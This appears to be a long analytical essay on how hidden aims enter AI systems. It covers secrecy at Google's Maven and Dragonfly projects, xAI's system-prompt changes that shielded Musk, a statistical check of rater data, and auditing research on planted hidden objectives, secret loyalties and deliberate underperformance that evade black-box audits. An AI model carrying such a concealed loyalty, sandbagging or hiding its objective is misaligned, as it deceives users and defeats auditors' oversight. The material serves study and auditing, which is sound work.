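Will Pleskow, an account executive at Figure Eight, confirmed that the workers did not know they were working for Google or for the military. He said customers could choose to show their names but mostly stayed anonymous. A former worker told The Intercept that people usually got a reason for a task, such as drawing boxes around a product to help machines recognise it, but were not told which company would receive the data.

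A reason of that kind would have been true for Maven. Figure Eight also labelled images for driverless cars, so a worker who wondered about the purpose could have assumed it was that. Aerial images might have puzzled some workers, but mapmakers need those too. Google did not have to invent a story, and the missing customer name was not a warning sign because most tasks didn't name the customer. Similar arrangements still exist. Pulitzer Center's *Gig Workers in Africa Have Been Helping the US Military* describes one at Appen, another gig-work company with military contracts.

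Google's own employees found out about the project well before the crowd workers did. *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones* (Conger and Cameron, 2018), published on 6 March 2018, reported that information about the project had appeared on an internal mailing list the week before. According to a magazine extract published by the AI Now Institute, an engineer named Liz Fong-Jones also drew attention to it in an internal blog post. The secrecy therefore first broke when employees told one another, about five months after the labelling began. It is unclear how many people at Google had known until then.

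The article about Figure Eight came out in February 2019, about 16 months after Google sent the first images. Even then, a worker who had labelled rooftops for an anonymous customer probably could not tell whether it was Google. Pleskow said in September 2018 that he knew of no discontent among the workers. That is weak evidence that they approved, because few of them can have known then that there was anything to object to.

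Google's executives told employees that the Maven contract was worth only $9 million, but internal documents showed that the company expected it to grow to $250 million. When The Intercept asked whether crowd workers were still contributing to Maven, Google referred the question to Figure Eight, which did not answer. Fei-Fei Li, the chief scientist for AI at Google's cloud business, had worried in an email quoted by Fortune (2018) that the media might say Google was "secretly building AI weapons". After a staff petition and several resignations, Google said it would not renew the contract. By 2026, however, it had agreed to let the military use its models in classified systems for "any lawful purpose", according to Fortune (2026).

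### What Clarifai's engineers knew

In the summer of 2017 the Pentagon also hired Clarifai, a New York start-up, to work on Maven. Clarifai's software recognised what was in a picture, and customers used it to find indecent images on web forums or to sort items in online shops. Bloomberg's *How One AI Startup Decided to Embrace Military Work, Despite Controversy* reports that about ten people worked on the project. Matt Zeiler, the founder and chief executive, offered them financial incentives and warned that they might have to work through holidays. At first they worked in a windowless room with covered glass doors.

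Accounts differ on what these people knew when they started. Three former employees told Bloomberg that Zeiler did not at first fully explain the project, even to those working directly on it, and that he had treated no other contract this way. In NPR's *When Technology Can Be Used to Build Weapons*, Zeiler says he briefed everyone he asked to take part before anyone wrote a line of code. But someone who worked on the project told NPR that many people in the room were not entirely clear what the technology was for. They learned more over the following months, including from an email that briefly mentioned Project Maven.

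Zeiler gave the company's version in Clarifai's *Why We're Part of Project Maven* (2018). He wrote that once Clarifai had a contract, it had described the project to all its staff as a "government initiative" and had told everyone on the team "the nature of the work". Two people asked to leave the project, and the company moved them.

Both sides may be telling the truth. An engineer can know that the job is to find objects in aerial video for a government customer without knowing what the customer will do with the results. "Government initiative" is true but incomplete, because it could describe disaster relief as well as drone warfare. Some employees also had reason to assume the work was civilian. Three people told Bloomberg that Clarifai had discussed military contracts a few years earlier and decided to avoid them, although Zeiler said he had never ruled them out.

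The first public disclosure came from Amy Liu, a member of the team. In June 2018 she complained to the Department of Defense that Clarifai had suffered a security breach, and then described the company's work on Maven to *Wired*. Axios' *AI company working on DOD project reportedly breached* (2018) reported the allegation that someone in Russia had hacked the company and that it had not immediately told the Pentagon. Clarifai replied that it had found an untargeted bot on an isolated research server, and that the bot had not reached any data or code. The dispute over the breach revealed Clarifai's role in Maven, which the company had kept from the public for roughly a year.

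Liz O'Sullivan, who explained Clarifai's products to customers, used to wonder what was happening behind the covered doors. In January 2019 she wrote to Zeiler and the whole staff to ask whether the company's technology would end up in weapons. About a week later, she says, he told a staff meeting that it probably would, including in autonomous weapons. Zeiler does not deny this. By then the contract was about 18 months old, and nobody could have inferred his answer from the words "government initiative".

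### How many people knew about Dragonfly

Google ran a censored search engine in China from 2006 to 2010, then withdrew it, citing Chinese censorship and hacking. In 2016 a few executives, including chief executive Sundar Pichai, began discussing a new one, and engineers joined them in early 2017. The Intercept's *Google Shut Out Privacy and Security Teams From Secret China Project* (2018) describes a phone app that would blacklist thousands of terms, such as "human rights" and "Nobel Prize", and link people's searches to their phone numbers.

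Before Dragonfly became public, Google had briefed about 0.35% of its 88,000 employees on the project, according to The Intercept's *Inside Google’s Effort to Develop a Censored Search Engine in China* (2018). That is about 300 people. In a memo described by The Intercept (2018), an engineer whom Google had asked to work on Dragonfly later counted at least 215 employees who seemed to be working on it full-time. The figures are compatible because Google had also briefed legal and policy staff and some members of the Gmail and YouTube teams.

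Most of these people seem to have known what they were working on. One group built the censorship into the search results, and others adapted the weather and sports results for China or designed the app. It would have been hard to do any of this without knowing that the product was for China, where Google could not legally offer uncensored search. An anonymous employee who had read the memo told The Intercept that leaders had "misled engineers" about the nature of their work. But this is one person's opinion, and the article does not say that the employee had worked on Dragonfly.

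The secrecy mainly kept the teams apart from each other and from the rest of the company. Yonatan Zunger, a senior engineer who worked on Dragonfly in 2017, said its teams could barely communicate, even about technical questions, except through the staff of Scott Beaumont, Google's head of operations in China. He called this highly unusual at Google, even for very confidential work. Leaders often discussed the project only verbally and took no notes at high-level meetings. Some staff heard they could lose their jobs for discussing it with colleagues outside the project. If teammates asked what they were working on, they were to "deflect questions".

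The rules also stopped employees from checking what Beaumont told them. Three sources told The Intercept that Beaumont said Google co-founder Sergey Brin had met senior Chinese officials and said he wanted to return to the Chinese market. That would have reassured employees who remembered that Brin had argued for leaving China in 2010. But the rules barred them from raising the subject with Brin, Pichai or other top leaders. In August 2018 Brin told employees that he had known nothing about Dragonfly until the press exposed it.

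Two people on the project suspected that Beaumont had misrepresented Brin's position, but they were guessing, and Brin had his own reasons to distance himself from an unpopular project. Either way, an employee with doubts could not have asked Brin without breaking the rules.

### The privacy review

Google required its legal, privacy and security teams to review every new product. In January 2017 it assigned Zunger to produce Dragonfly's privacy review. He and three anonymous colleagues told The Intercept that Beaumont opposed this work from the start and wanted the review to be a formality.

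The reviewers planned to ask whether hackers could break into the system, whether Chinese users would control their own data, and whether the app might lead people to reveal things about themselves by accident. These are routine questions for a search engine. According to Zunger, Beaumont answered, "I don't know if I want you asking those questions."

The privacy and security teams, six to eight people, carried on anyway. Their report, more than a dozen pages long, concluded that the Chinese authorities would expect Google to function as part of their policing and surveillance system, and that Google would find it difficult or impossible to refuse their requests or even tell users about them.

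Zunger meant to present these findings to Pichai and other leaders, but the meeting kept being postponed. When it took place in late June 2017, nobody told him or the security team, so they missed it. He believed they were deliberately excluded. He left for another company soon afterwards and does not know what happened to the report.

Google declined to answer questions for the article, and Beaumont did not respond. Caesar Sengupta, a Google executive who helped lead the project, replied on Twitter that there had been "no sidelining of privacy and security" (Gallagher, 2018, *Leadership of Google's Dragonfly Project*). Gallagher had reported the claims himself, so he was defending his own work. But Zunger put his name to a detailed account that three colleagues supported, which deserves more weight than a general denial from one of the managers responsible.

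Beaumont could not hide the purpose from the reviewers, because they had to know what the product did to review it. If Zunger is right, Beaumont and the other managers controlled who heard the reviewers' conclusions. Zunger said he could not have approved the project in good conscience and would probably have resigned over it if he had not already had a job offer. But he did not speak publicly until November 2018, so his objections did not reveal the project while it was still secret.

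### The leak and the shared source code

The project stayed secret for more than 18 months. The Intercept first published details of it on 1 August 2018, drawing on confidential documents and an anonymous source with knowledge of the project. The source had moral objections to helping a government censor its people and thought the public had a right to know.

Inside Google, the article immediately led to more disclosures. A research scientist who later resigned over Dragonfly described that month in The Intercept (2018). On the day the news broke, someone who had worked on the project wrote on a company forum that it was "just as bad as the leak mentions". Other employees started searching Google's source code, most of which any of its engineers could read. Managers had hidden much of Dragonfly's code, but the employees still found a blacklist containing "human rights", a link between searches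 and phone numbers, and code that would show Chinese air-quality readings only from an unnamed source in Beijing.

According to the engineer's memo, the project's code went back to May 2017. Thousands of engineers may therefore have had access to at least some of it for over a year, but there is no report that anyone outside the project noticed it before the leak. They had no reason to look and did not know what to search for. A data engineer with access to a slanted data set could miss the slant for the same reasons.

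Google then closed some of these gaps. It shut off access to documents about Dragonfly, and engineers on the project hid the rest of their code. When the memo began to circulate among critics in September, the human resources department emailed people ordering them to delete their copies. Recipients found that the emails contained trackers that showed when they had read them.

Google at first declined to comment publicly on "speculation about future plans". On 16 August Pichai told employees that the project was "exploratory" and in its "early stages", and in October he called it an experiment. But managers had told the Dragonfly teams in late July to get the search engine ready to launch within weeks if Beijing approved. "Exploratory" was defensible in that Google did not have that approval and might never have got it, but it was plainly misleading to the people writing the code. As many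 as 1,400 employees signed a letter, quoted by Fortune (2018), complaining that they had learned of the project from the news and could not make ethical decisions about their work without knowing what it was.

### The search data from 265.com

Dragonfly depended on information about what people in China search for. Google could get this from 265.com, a Chinese web directory it had bought in 2008. The site's search box passed searches on to Baidu, China's leading search engine, but Google appears to have stored them first.

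The Intercept's *Google’s Secret China Project “Effectively Ended” After Internal Confrontation* (2018) explains how the engineers used this data. At least one of them obtained an access key and collected large sets of searches from the site. The team ran sample searches through Google to see which websites came up. A tool called BeaconTower then checked whether China's national internet filter blocked each website. The engineers added the blocked sites to a list of thousands that Dragonfly would remove from its results.

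Google restricted the analysis of people's searches, and its privacy staff were supposed to review any such work. But the privacy team learned that engineers were analyzing searches only when The Intercept reported it from leaked documents in August 2018, a week after the first leak. Zunger's review the year before had not brought the data to the team's attention.

Members of the privacy team then confronted the executives in charge. After several discussions, Google told the engineers to stop using the 265.com data, so they had to use Chinese-language searches by people in countries such as the United States and Malaysia instead. But those people search for different things, so the team could hardly improve the accuracy of results for users in mainland China. One source told The Intercept that the 265.com data was "integral" and that losing it had stopped progress. By December Google had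 moved several groups of engineers to other work, and two sources said Dragonfly had effectively ended.

The privacy team had more power over the data than over the project as a whole. Executives could leave Zunger out of a meeting and carry on, but once the privacy team knew about the 265.com searches, it could point to a specific company rule that the engineers had broken, without having to settle whether Google should be in China. Losing the data seems to have hindered the engineers more directly than the protests did. It was probably not the only reason work stopped, since the leak, the public criticism and the American trade war with China also made a launch less likely.

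### Budgets, code changes and promotions

In mid-December 2018, Sengupta told the Dragonfly staff in a confidential message that Google had "no plans to launch". Some employees outside the project did not trust this and began monitoring the company's internal systems. The Intercept (2019) reports that they counted about 500 changes to the code for the Chinese apps in December and more than 400 over January and February. About 100 people were still assigned to the project's cost centre, the part of the budget that paid for it.

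The employees suspected that development was continuing. The monthly totals were inconclusive, because they had varied between about 150 and 500 since August 2017. December's was at the top of that range, but the next two months averaged little more than 200. Other sources at Google suggested that people were finishing work they had already started, as managers had told them to. Google later stated that there was "no work being undertaken on such a project" and that the team had moved on. The code counts are consistent with that explanation, but the employees could at least check management's claim against records that management had not written for them.

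Promotions also made Dragonfly harder to keep secret. Google employees normally grade each other's projects once a year, and managers use the results to decide whom to promote. According to The Intercept (2019), executives kept Dragonfly's documents out of the review system and set up closed committees of senior managers who already knew about the project. Fewer than a dozen top managers took part. Two Google sources thought the executives feared that an ordinary review would let people across the company examine the work. Staff who had spent up to two years on Dragonfly still needed credit for it, so the managers had to create a secret version of a routine personnel process, and someone who knew about that process also told a reporter.

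## Neutrality and brand-safety work at AI companies

Large AI companies work openly on political neutrality and brand safety, have good reasons to do so, and sometimes publish the results. The name "political neutrality" or "brand safety" would therefore give an annotator no reason to be suspicious of a task. Managers of a project with such a name would not need to hide it, as Dragonfly's managers hid theirs from most of Google, where many employees would have objected.

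### Why companies do this work

A chatbot that falsely accuses a named person of a crime can harm that person and expose its maker to a lawsuit. Bad training data makes such accusations more likely. In June 2025 Elon Musk asked users of X, his social network, for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to train xAI's chatbot, Grok. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) lists some of Grok's false replies, including a claim that Michelle Obama is a man. An annotator who keeps such claims out of a model's answers does useful work. The guideline for that work might include an instruction to avoid unproven allegations, as did the hypothetical "brand safety" guideline that protected a chief executive's businesses.

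A list of company names can also have an ordinary purpose. The trade publication MediaPost describes "brand bias", in which a model favours some brands because of patterns in its training data. A team correcting this bias would need to know which brands to check.

Companies care about political neutrality because users notice when a model lacks it. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, the political economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors found that users overwhelmingly saw some of the most popular models as left-leaning. With a small change to their instructions, many of the models gave more neutral answers, which more users trusted.

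The US government has added a financial reason for neutrality work. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), that tells agencies to buy only language models developed under two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and admit uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", forbids developers to intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily find out about them. A vendor can meet the latter condition by disclosing, for example, the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. A vendor that breaks the terms and does not fix the violation can lose the contract and have to pay for the model's removal.

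In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Russell Vought (2025), the head of the White House budget office, told agencies how to apply the order. They had until 11 March 2026 to change their purchasing policies. Every vendor of a language model must supply its acceptable use rules, a summary document about the model, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that break the principles. Agencies can also ask for more, such as bias test results. The memo excludes national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the principles to them too. In May 2026, the Department of Energy (2026) issued guidance on these requirements to its contracting staff.

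A manager who sets up a neutrality project can therefore cite a real order and deadline, and a possible loss of government business. These rules would probably not expose a secret loyalty, because favouring one businessman may be neither partisan nor ideological, although a model that hid true facts about him would break the truth-seeking principle. Vought also advises agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data where they can, and his list of items to request does not include preference data.

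### What the published tests measure

In October 2025 OpenAI described its own test in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025). The company wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions of each topic ranging from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. Another model then graded the answers for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint;
- echoing and amplifying the user's political stance;
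- presenting political opinions as the model's own;
- covering only one side where several are legitimate;
- refusing to discuss a political question without good reason.

OpenAI found that bias was rare and mild on neutral questions and moderate on emotionally charged ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is worse, the older models GPT-4o and o3 scored 0.107 and 0.138. The newer GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers showed signs of political bias. That figure is low partly because most people ask ChatGPT about other things, as OpenAI acknowledges, and it doesn't give the share of political answers that were biased.

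A month later Anthropic published a different test in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). It used 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, each pair approaching a topic from opposite political sides. A model might have to write about Democratic health policy and then about Republican health policy. If it wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other, it got a low score for even-handedness. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Anthropic's two Claude models 95% and 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Anthropic's own model graded the responses, but the results were broadly similar when GPT-5 graded them instead. Anthropic warns that differences in how the models were set up could have affected the scores.

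Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic was highlighting its neutrality while the Trump administration intensified its campaign against "woke AI". The company may have published its neutrality work partly because of that campaign, but it had been reporting bias tests since February 2025, before the administration's order.

Results also depend heavily on the question, since a model can give balanced explanations of policy and still pick the same party nearly every time when someone makes it choose. In October 2026 Convovo, a research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 American election races and told them not to hedge. According to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92% of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97%. OpenAI objected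 that the researchers had used its developer interface, not ChatGPT. A Ukrainian report, Сизов's *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (2026), confirms that the consumer apps refused to answer, but adds that Parikh later got similar recommendations from them with simple prompts.

All these tests look for a political lean. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish this from hidden triggers and secret loyalties, and call it the least worrying kind of deliberate tampering because ordinary evaluations can detect it fairly easily. A model could score 97% for even-handedness between the parties and still protect one executive from criticism, because the score depends on how the model treats opposing political views.

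A tester could, however, adapt Anthropic's method to executives by keeping the paired format and replacing the two parties with two chief executives who face similar accusations.

### What xAI told the people who trained Grok

Annotators at xAI, whom the company calls AI tutors, know which company they work for and which model they are training, whereas the crowd workers at Figure Eight did not know that Google was the customer.

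xAI also gave the tutors explicit political instructions, which an investigation by the news site Business Insider made public. The AI researcher Aaron Snoswell writes in *How do you stop an AI model from turning Nazi?* that xAI told tutors to look for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". Its onboarding documents said that Grok should not "impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias", but also that tutors should avoid answers that claimed both sides of a debate had merit when they did not. Built In's *Everything You Need to Know About xAI, the Company Behind Grok* cites the same investigation and adds that reviewers had to challenge Grok's answers on feminism, socialism and other progressive topics.

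The instruction about debates is reasonable in itself, since a model should not pretend that there are two equally good views on whether the Earth is flat. The instruction's effect depends on who decides which debates are one-sided. If tutors apply it mainly to progressive claims, they will push the model to the right while still following a reasonable rule.

The tutors could see this because the documents named the targets and Musk said much the same in public. Fox News' *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform* reported that in March 2026 an xAI spokesperson advertised the latest Grok as "the only non-woke AI in existence". The tutors' work is therefore evidence that people will knowingly train a model towards a political aim their employer has announced, but not that a company can hide such an aim from them.

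Another change at xAI better illustrates an aim that management had not explained. The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* reports that Musk pushed for a new measure of how long people spent talking to Grok, and that xAI began to allow sexual material as part of a drive to make it more popular. The Greek site enikos.gr's *Grok*, which retells the Post's reporting, describes how the staff who worked on training data learned of the change. In spring 2025 xAI asked them to sign a statement agreeing to work with sexual, violent and otherwise disturbing content. Some, who had joined a company that claimed to be speeding up scientific discovery, wondered whether it was now willing to produce anything that would attract and keep users. Over the following months the staff had to listen to users' sexual conversations with Grok, including some from Tesla cars, while training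 the chatbot to take part in them.

These employees guessed the new direction from a legal form. xAI had to warn them about the material, and they could tell from the warning what kind of product they would be helping to build. A contributor may also learn more from a confidentiality agreement or an unusual liability waiver than from the official task description, because lawyers write those documents to cover what will really happen.

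Some xAI staff have also refused work once they understood it. Ars Technica's *xAI workers balked over training request to help “give Grok a face”* cites internal messages in which employees declined to join a project they found invasive. They could refuse because they would have noticed themselves doing what the project required.

People can also contribute to an AI's training without labelling data. In August 2026 Musk told employees of his rocket company SpaceX that Grok would learn from internal company data, including their work, according to Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Tells SpaceX Staff Grok Will Be Trained On Their Work*. He was open about this and called the employees the AI's "parents". But an engineer who knows that their documents will train Grok still doesn't know what Grok will learn from them, and has no guideline to question or ratings to inspect.

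### The prompt changes of February and May 2025

Twice in 2025, xAI said that an employee had improperly changed Grok's system prompt. A system prompt is easier to examine than training data, because it is plain text and users can sometimes get the model to repeat it.

In February, users asked Grok 3 who spread the most misinformation on X and then asked to see how it had reached its answer. They found an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, an engineer at xAI, said that a former OpenAI employee who had not yet absorbed xAI's culture had made the change because they thought it would help. He said that Musk was not involved and that xAI had reversed the change as soon as users pointed it out. When Fortune (2025) later asked the same question, Grok answered that Musk did amplify disinformation.

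VentureBeat reported that critics saw the instruction as a way to protect the reputation of xAI's founder, which it would have done. Of the incidents in this section, it comes closest to the imagined "brand safety" list, because it named particular people and shielded them from a particular criticism. But anyone who read it could see whom it protected, so whoever wrote it must have known. Nobody outside xAI has established whether the employee acted alone, as Babuschkin said, or on a hint from someone more senior.

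In May, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked it about baseball, animals or taxes. Musk and Trump were promoting the same unfounded claim around that time. xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day before giving an explanation, which Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* quotes. The company said that somebody had made "an unauthorized modification" at about 3:15 in the morning on 14 May, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and that this violated xAI's policies and "core values". The company did not name the person or give a motive.

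Musk's statements on the subject are a reason to ask whether he knew about the change to the prompt, but they are not evidence that he did. An employee might have made it to please him, to embarrass him or out of personal conviction. xAI's records of who edited the prompt and who requested the edit would probably have settled the matter, but the company has published only its conclusion.

After the May incident, xAI promised to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and it began publishing Grok's system prompts. If its account of February was true, xAI had by then known for almost three months that one employee could put a politically loaded instruction into a public product, which is poor security even if nobody had a hidden aim.

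Because xAI was publishing Grok's prompts, reporters could read the instructions it added over the first weekend of July. These told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) covered the complaints that followed. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI temporarily took it offline. Musk said the chatbot had been "too compliant to user prompts". Experts who spoke to Czopek thought that its instructions and training material had both probably played a part.

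*The New York Times* later measured the effect of such changes. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* explains that reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from a survey by NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, under the different system prompts xAI had used over time. According to FlowingData (2025), updates up to 11 July had moved the answers to more than half the questions to the right. The answers to about a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion, had moved to the left.

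Some changes to Grok closely followed Musk's complaints. WUSF (2025) reports that when Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilization, Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and Grok's answer changed to low fertility rates. This is good evidence that Musk's opinions influenced Grok. However, he announced the correction publicly, so it was not covert, and the leftward shifts suggest that xAI could not control the results precisely.

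### Grok 4 and Musk's opinions

Grok 4, released on 9 July 2025, sometimes searched X for Musk's posts about the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians when users asked for its view on the conflict. No published instruction explained this behavior. The press report *New Grok AI model surprises experts by checking Elon Musk's views* describes one such search, which returned 10 web pages and 19 posts. The model answered "Israel" after writing in its displayed reasoning that "Elon Musk's stance could provide context, given his influence".

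Grok's behaviour was inconsistent. The blogger Simon Willison and two others saw it look up Musk's views, but another user saw it search for its own earlier statements and answer "Palestine".

xAI's explanation, which Willison quotes, was that the model knew it had no opinions of its own. Because it also knew that xAI had made it, it searched for what the company or Musk might have said and tried to agree with them. xAI added a line to the prompt requiring answers to come from Grok's own independent analysis.

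This explanation is plausible. Grok's training data probably included a great deal about its owner, and a model asked for a personal view needs some basis for one. The inconsistent searches are also easier to explain this way than by a fixed rule to follow Musk. But outsiders cannot confirm the explanation without knowing what was in Grok 4's training data or which answers xAI rewarded. Tutors might have preferred answers that agreed with Musk without anyone planning for the model to consult him, or someone might have planned it. The public evidence does not distinguish between these possibilities. The new line in the prompt changed the model's instructions without retraining it.

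Users discovered the behaviour because xAI's interface showed them the searches. The published bias tests would have been less likely to reveal it. OpenAI's test, for example, excluded web search. Grok 4 scored 96% for even-handedness in Anthropic's test that November, but xAI had changed the prompt by then, so the score is not evidence against what users saw in July. A buyer can learn little from a good political score about a model's relationship with its owner.

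Snoswell thinks Musk's approach is more honest than his competitors' in one way, because people can trace Grok's behaviour to opinions Musk has stated publicly, but more deceptive in another, because Musk claims objectivity while building in his own views. Both points seem right, and they explain why Grok is of limited use as a model for a hidden scheme. Reporters knew to look for Musk's influence because he kept talking about it. A quieter owner with the same control over the prompt and the tutors might have attracted much less attention.

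### A check across four executives

A reviewer with access to all the preference data can sort it by name and see whether raters treated one person differently, without having to rely on an owner's public statements.

In an invented example, a reviewer finds 400 judgments on questions about criticism of four executives, 100 for each. In each judgment, a rater chose between an answer that stated the criticism plainly and a *protective* answer, which played it down or left it out. Raters chose the protective answer in 82 of 100 cases for executive A and in 144 of 300 (48%) for the other three combined.

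The difference is 34 percentage points. To see whether chance could easily produce it, the reviewer first works out the overall share of protective choices, which is 226 out of 400, or 56.5%. If the raters had treated everyone alike, both groups should have been close to that figure. The standard test divides the observed difference by the amount of variation to expect from chance:

z = (0.82 − 0.48) / √(0.565 × 0.435 × (1/100 + 1/300)) ≈ 5.9

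Statisticians usually look more closely at a value above about 2. By chance alone, a value as large as 5.9 in either direction would occur about three times in a billion. The reviewer picked out A only after seeing the results, and any of the four could have stood out, so a fairer figure is about four times as high, or roughly one in a hundred million.

These odds assume that the 400 judgments were independent, which they probably were not. One strict rater might have supplied many of them, and some questions might have been near-copies of each other. If this made the variance four times what the formula assumes, z would fall by half, to about 3. The gap would still deserve an explanation, but the odds of one in a hundred million are not reliable.

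The reviewer should also look at the other three executives separately. If all three were near their 48% average, A would be a clear exception. But the same average could come from 74%, 50% and 20%, in which case raters seem to have treated all four executives differently, and A is merely at one end of the range.

An annotator who saw only A's items could not make this comparison. That person would have chosen the protective answer about 82% of the time and might reasonably have concluded that A attracts a lot of unfair accusations. Nothing in those 100 items shows that the rate is unusual. The comparison requires permission to see the whole file and a column that records whom each question is about, but no special technical skill.

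The reviewer can also count the names in the data and start with the most frequent, while an outside tester would have to guess whom a model might favour.

### Innocent explanations to rule out

A large gap shows that something differed between A and the others, but the reviewer should check several ordinary causes before concluding that anyone intended to favour A.

The criticisms may not have been comparable. If most accusations against A were baseless rumours and most of those against the others came from court judgments, good raters ought to have protected A more often. The reviewer can have somebody grade how well supported each accusation is, with the names removed, and then compare only accusations of similar strength. For some questions, the reviewer can also swap the names and give both versions to new raters. If the gap disappears, the content of the questions probably caused it,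 but if raters still protect A more often after the swap, the name itself is making a difference. Swapping works badly for well-known facts, since an accusation that is true of one executive may be false of another.

The answers may have differed in quality. A model that has read more about A might defend A accurately and in detail but defend the others only vaguely, and raters tend to like detail. To test this, the reviewer can ask raters to score how well each answer is written separately from how it treats the criticism.

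Different people may have judged the four sets of items. Anthropic found that human graders in a similar task agreed only 85% of the time, so two groups of honest raters can produce different figures. Even careful graders may be measuring different things. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes how GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed although one was polite and neutral but had not done what the user asked. Having the same raters judge a random mixture of all four executives' items would remove most of this problem. The reviewer should also define "protective" in writing before looking at the totals, and have someone who doesn't know the names apply the definition.

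The rules may have changed partway through. Suppose the company told raters in March to be more cautious about allegations, and most of A's items arrived in April. The rule change, rather than the person, would then explain the gap. Comparing items from the same weeks, rated under the same guideline, would show whether it did.

Finally, the company may have a written rule about A for a legitimate reason, such as a threat to sue. The reviewer cannot use the statistics to tell a legal precaution from a hidden favour, because either could produce the same 82%. The reviewer has to find out who asked for the rule, when, and whether the lawyers received similar threats from the other three. If they did and only A got a rule, the threat does not explain the gap.

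## What experiments show about reading a hidden aim from data or a model

A reviewer with all the preference data can sort it by name, but many people who might want to check a model have much less, perhaps only the finished model or some of the training data. Since 2025, several research groups have tested how much such a person could discover. They plant a hidden aim in a model and have other people, or AI systems, look for it. Because the researchers know what they planted, they can count how often the search succeeds.

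### Four teams and a concealed objective

Much of this work builds on *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, which Marks and colleagues published in March 2025. They trained a model to exploit 52 biases in a reward model, which are features that earn an answer a higher score than it should get, and to conceal that it was doing this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) reports that not every team succeeded even after tens of researcher-hours.

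Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, summarise the success rate of direct questioning of the model under realistic conditions as 0%. Tools that break a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts could recover the hidden objective.

Three successes out of four is encouraging, but the game was easier than a real audit in two ways. The teams knew something was wrong with the model, and an objective that affects 52 features of its answers probably leaves more traces than loyalty to one person. Investigators did much worse in a later game at the UK AI Security Institute. Kocher and colleagues report that two of the five models deliberately underperformed on some tests, and that the investigators classified only one of the five correctly.

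### Automated investigators and models that describe themselves

Human teams are expensive, and they cannot repeat an investigation once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI system as the investigator. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it would not readily disclose. One behaviour was a secret loyalty, a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

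With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used a second AI system to write many varied openings for the model to continue, raised the figure to 58.0%. Tools for inspecting the model's internal activity did less well. The success rate also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged across tools, it was 51.3% for the easiest group and 22.2% for the hardest.

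The investigator sometimes misread good evidence. One model became steadily more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. A tool described exactly this, but the investigator mistook it for flattery. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis is much easier than thinking of the right one. Their investigator ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model from 2025, and a more capable one might do better.

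Later work has tried to make models report their own hidden behaviour. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of models, each with a known behaviour, and then trained a single add-on that made each model describe what it had learned. The add-on can sometimes make an unfamiliar model describe a behaviour that it otherwise conceals.

An investigator with this add-on succeeded on 59% of AuditBench runs, against 53% for the next-best tool in the same comparison. The lead may be smaller, since Sheshadri and colleagues measured 58.0% for their own best tool. In *WaXup*, Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) improved the training of such add-ons by blending existing models to create extra examples. AuditBench models then described their hidden behaviour correctly 4.7 percentage points more often.

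Shenoy and colleagues also applied their add-on to a replica of the model from the four-team game. Across 100 questions, the replica admitted to 16 of its 52 biases with the add-on and two without it. It never said that it was trying to get high scores from the reward model, which was the aim connecting the biases. Similarly, an auditor could get a model to admit that it plays down criticism of several companies without learning that they all have the same owner.

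### A loyalty to one politician

Lamerton and Roger tested secret loyalty most directly. They used versions of Qwen 2.5, an openly available model, with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters (the numbers set during training). Each trained model favoured one politician. It encouraged harmful action when a user held extreme views that, if acted on, would help that politician, and otherwise behaved like a normal assistant.

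The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the test conversations that met its conditions and in at most 1% of conversations about other politicians. It hardly changed the models' answers to ordinary questions, so someone asking about recipes or tax forms would have had almost no chance of noticing it.

The researchers then gave auditors five levels of knowledge. At each level, they sent the model fixed prompts using five techniques and collected 150 replies. A person checked every reply that an AI judge had flagged as revealing the loyalty. The table shows the share of replies that the person confirmed.

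| What the auditor knew | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The condition that activates this loyalty | 0% | 0% | 0% |
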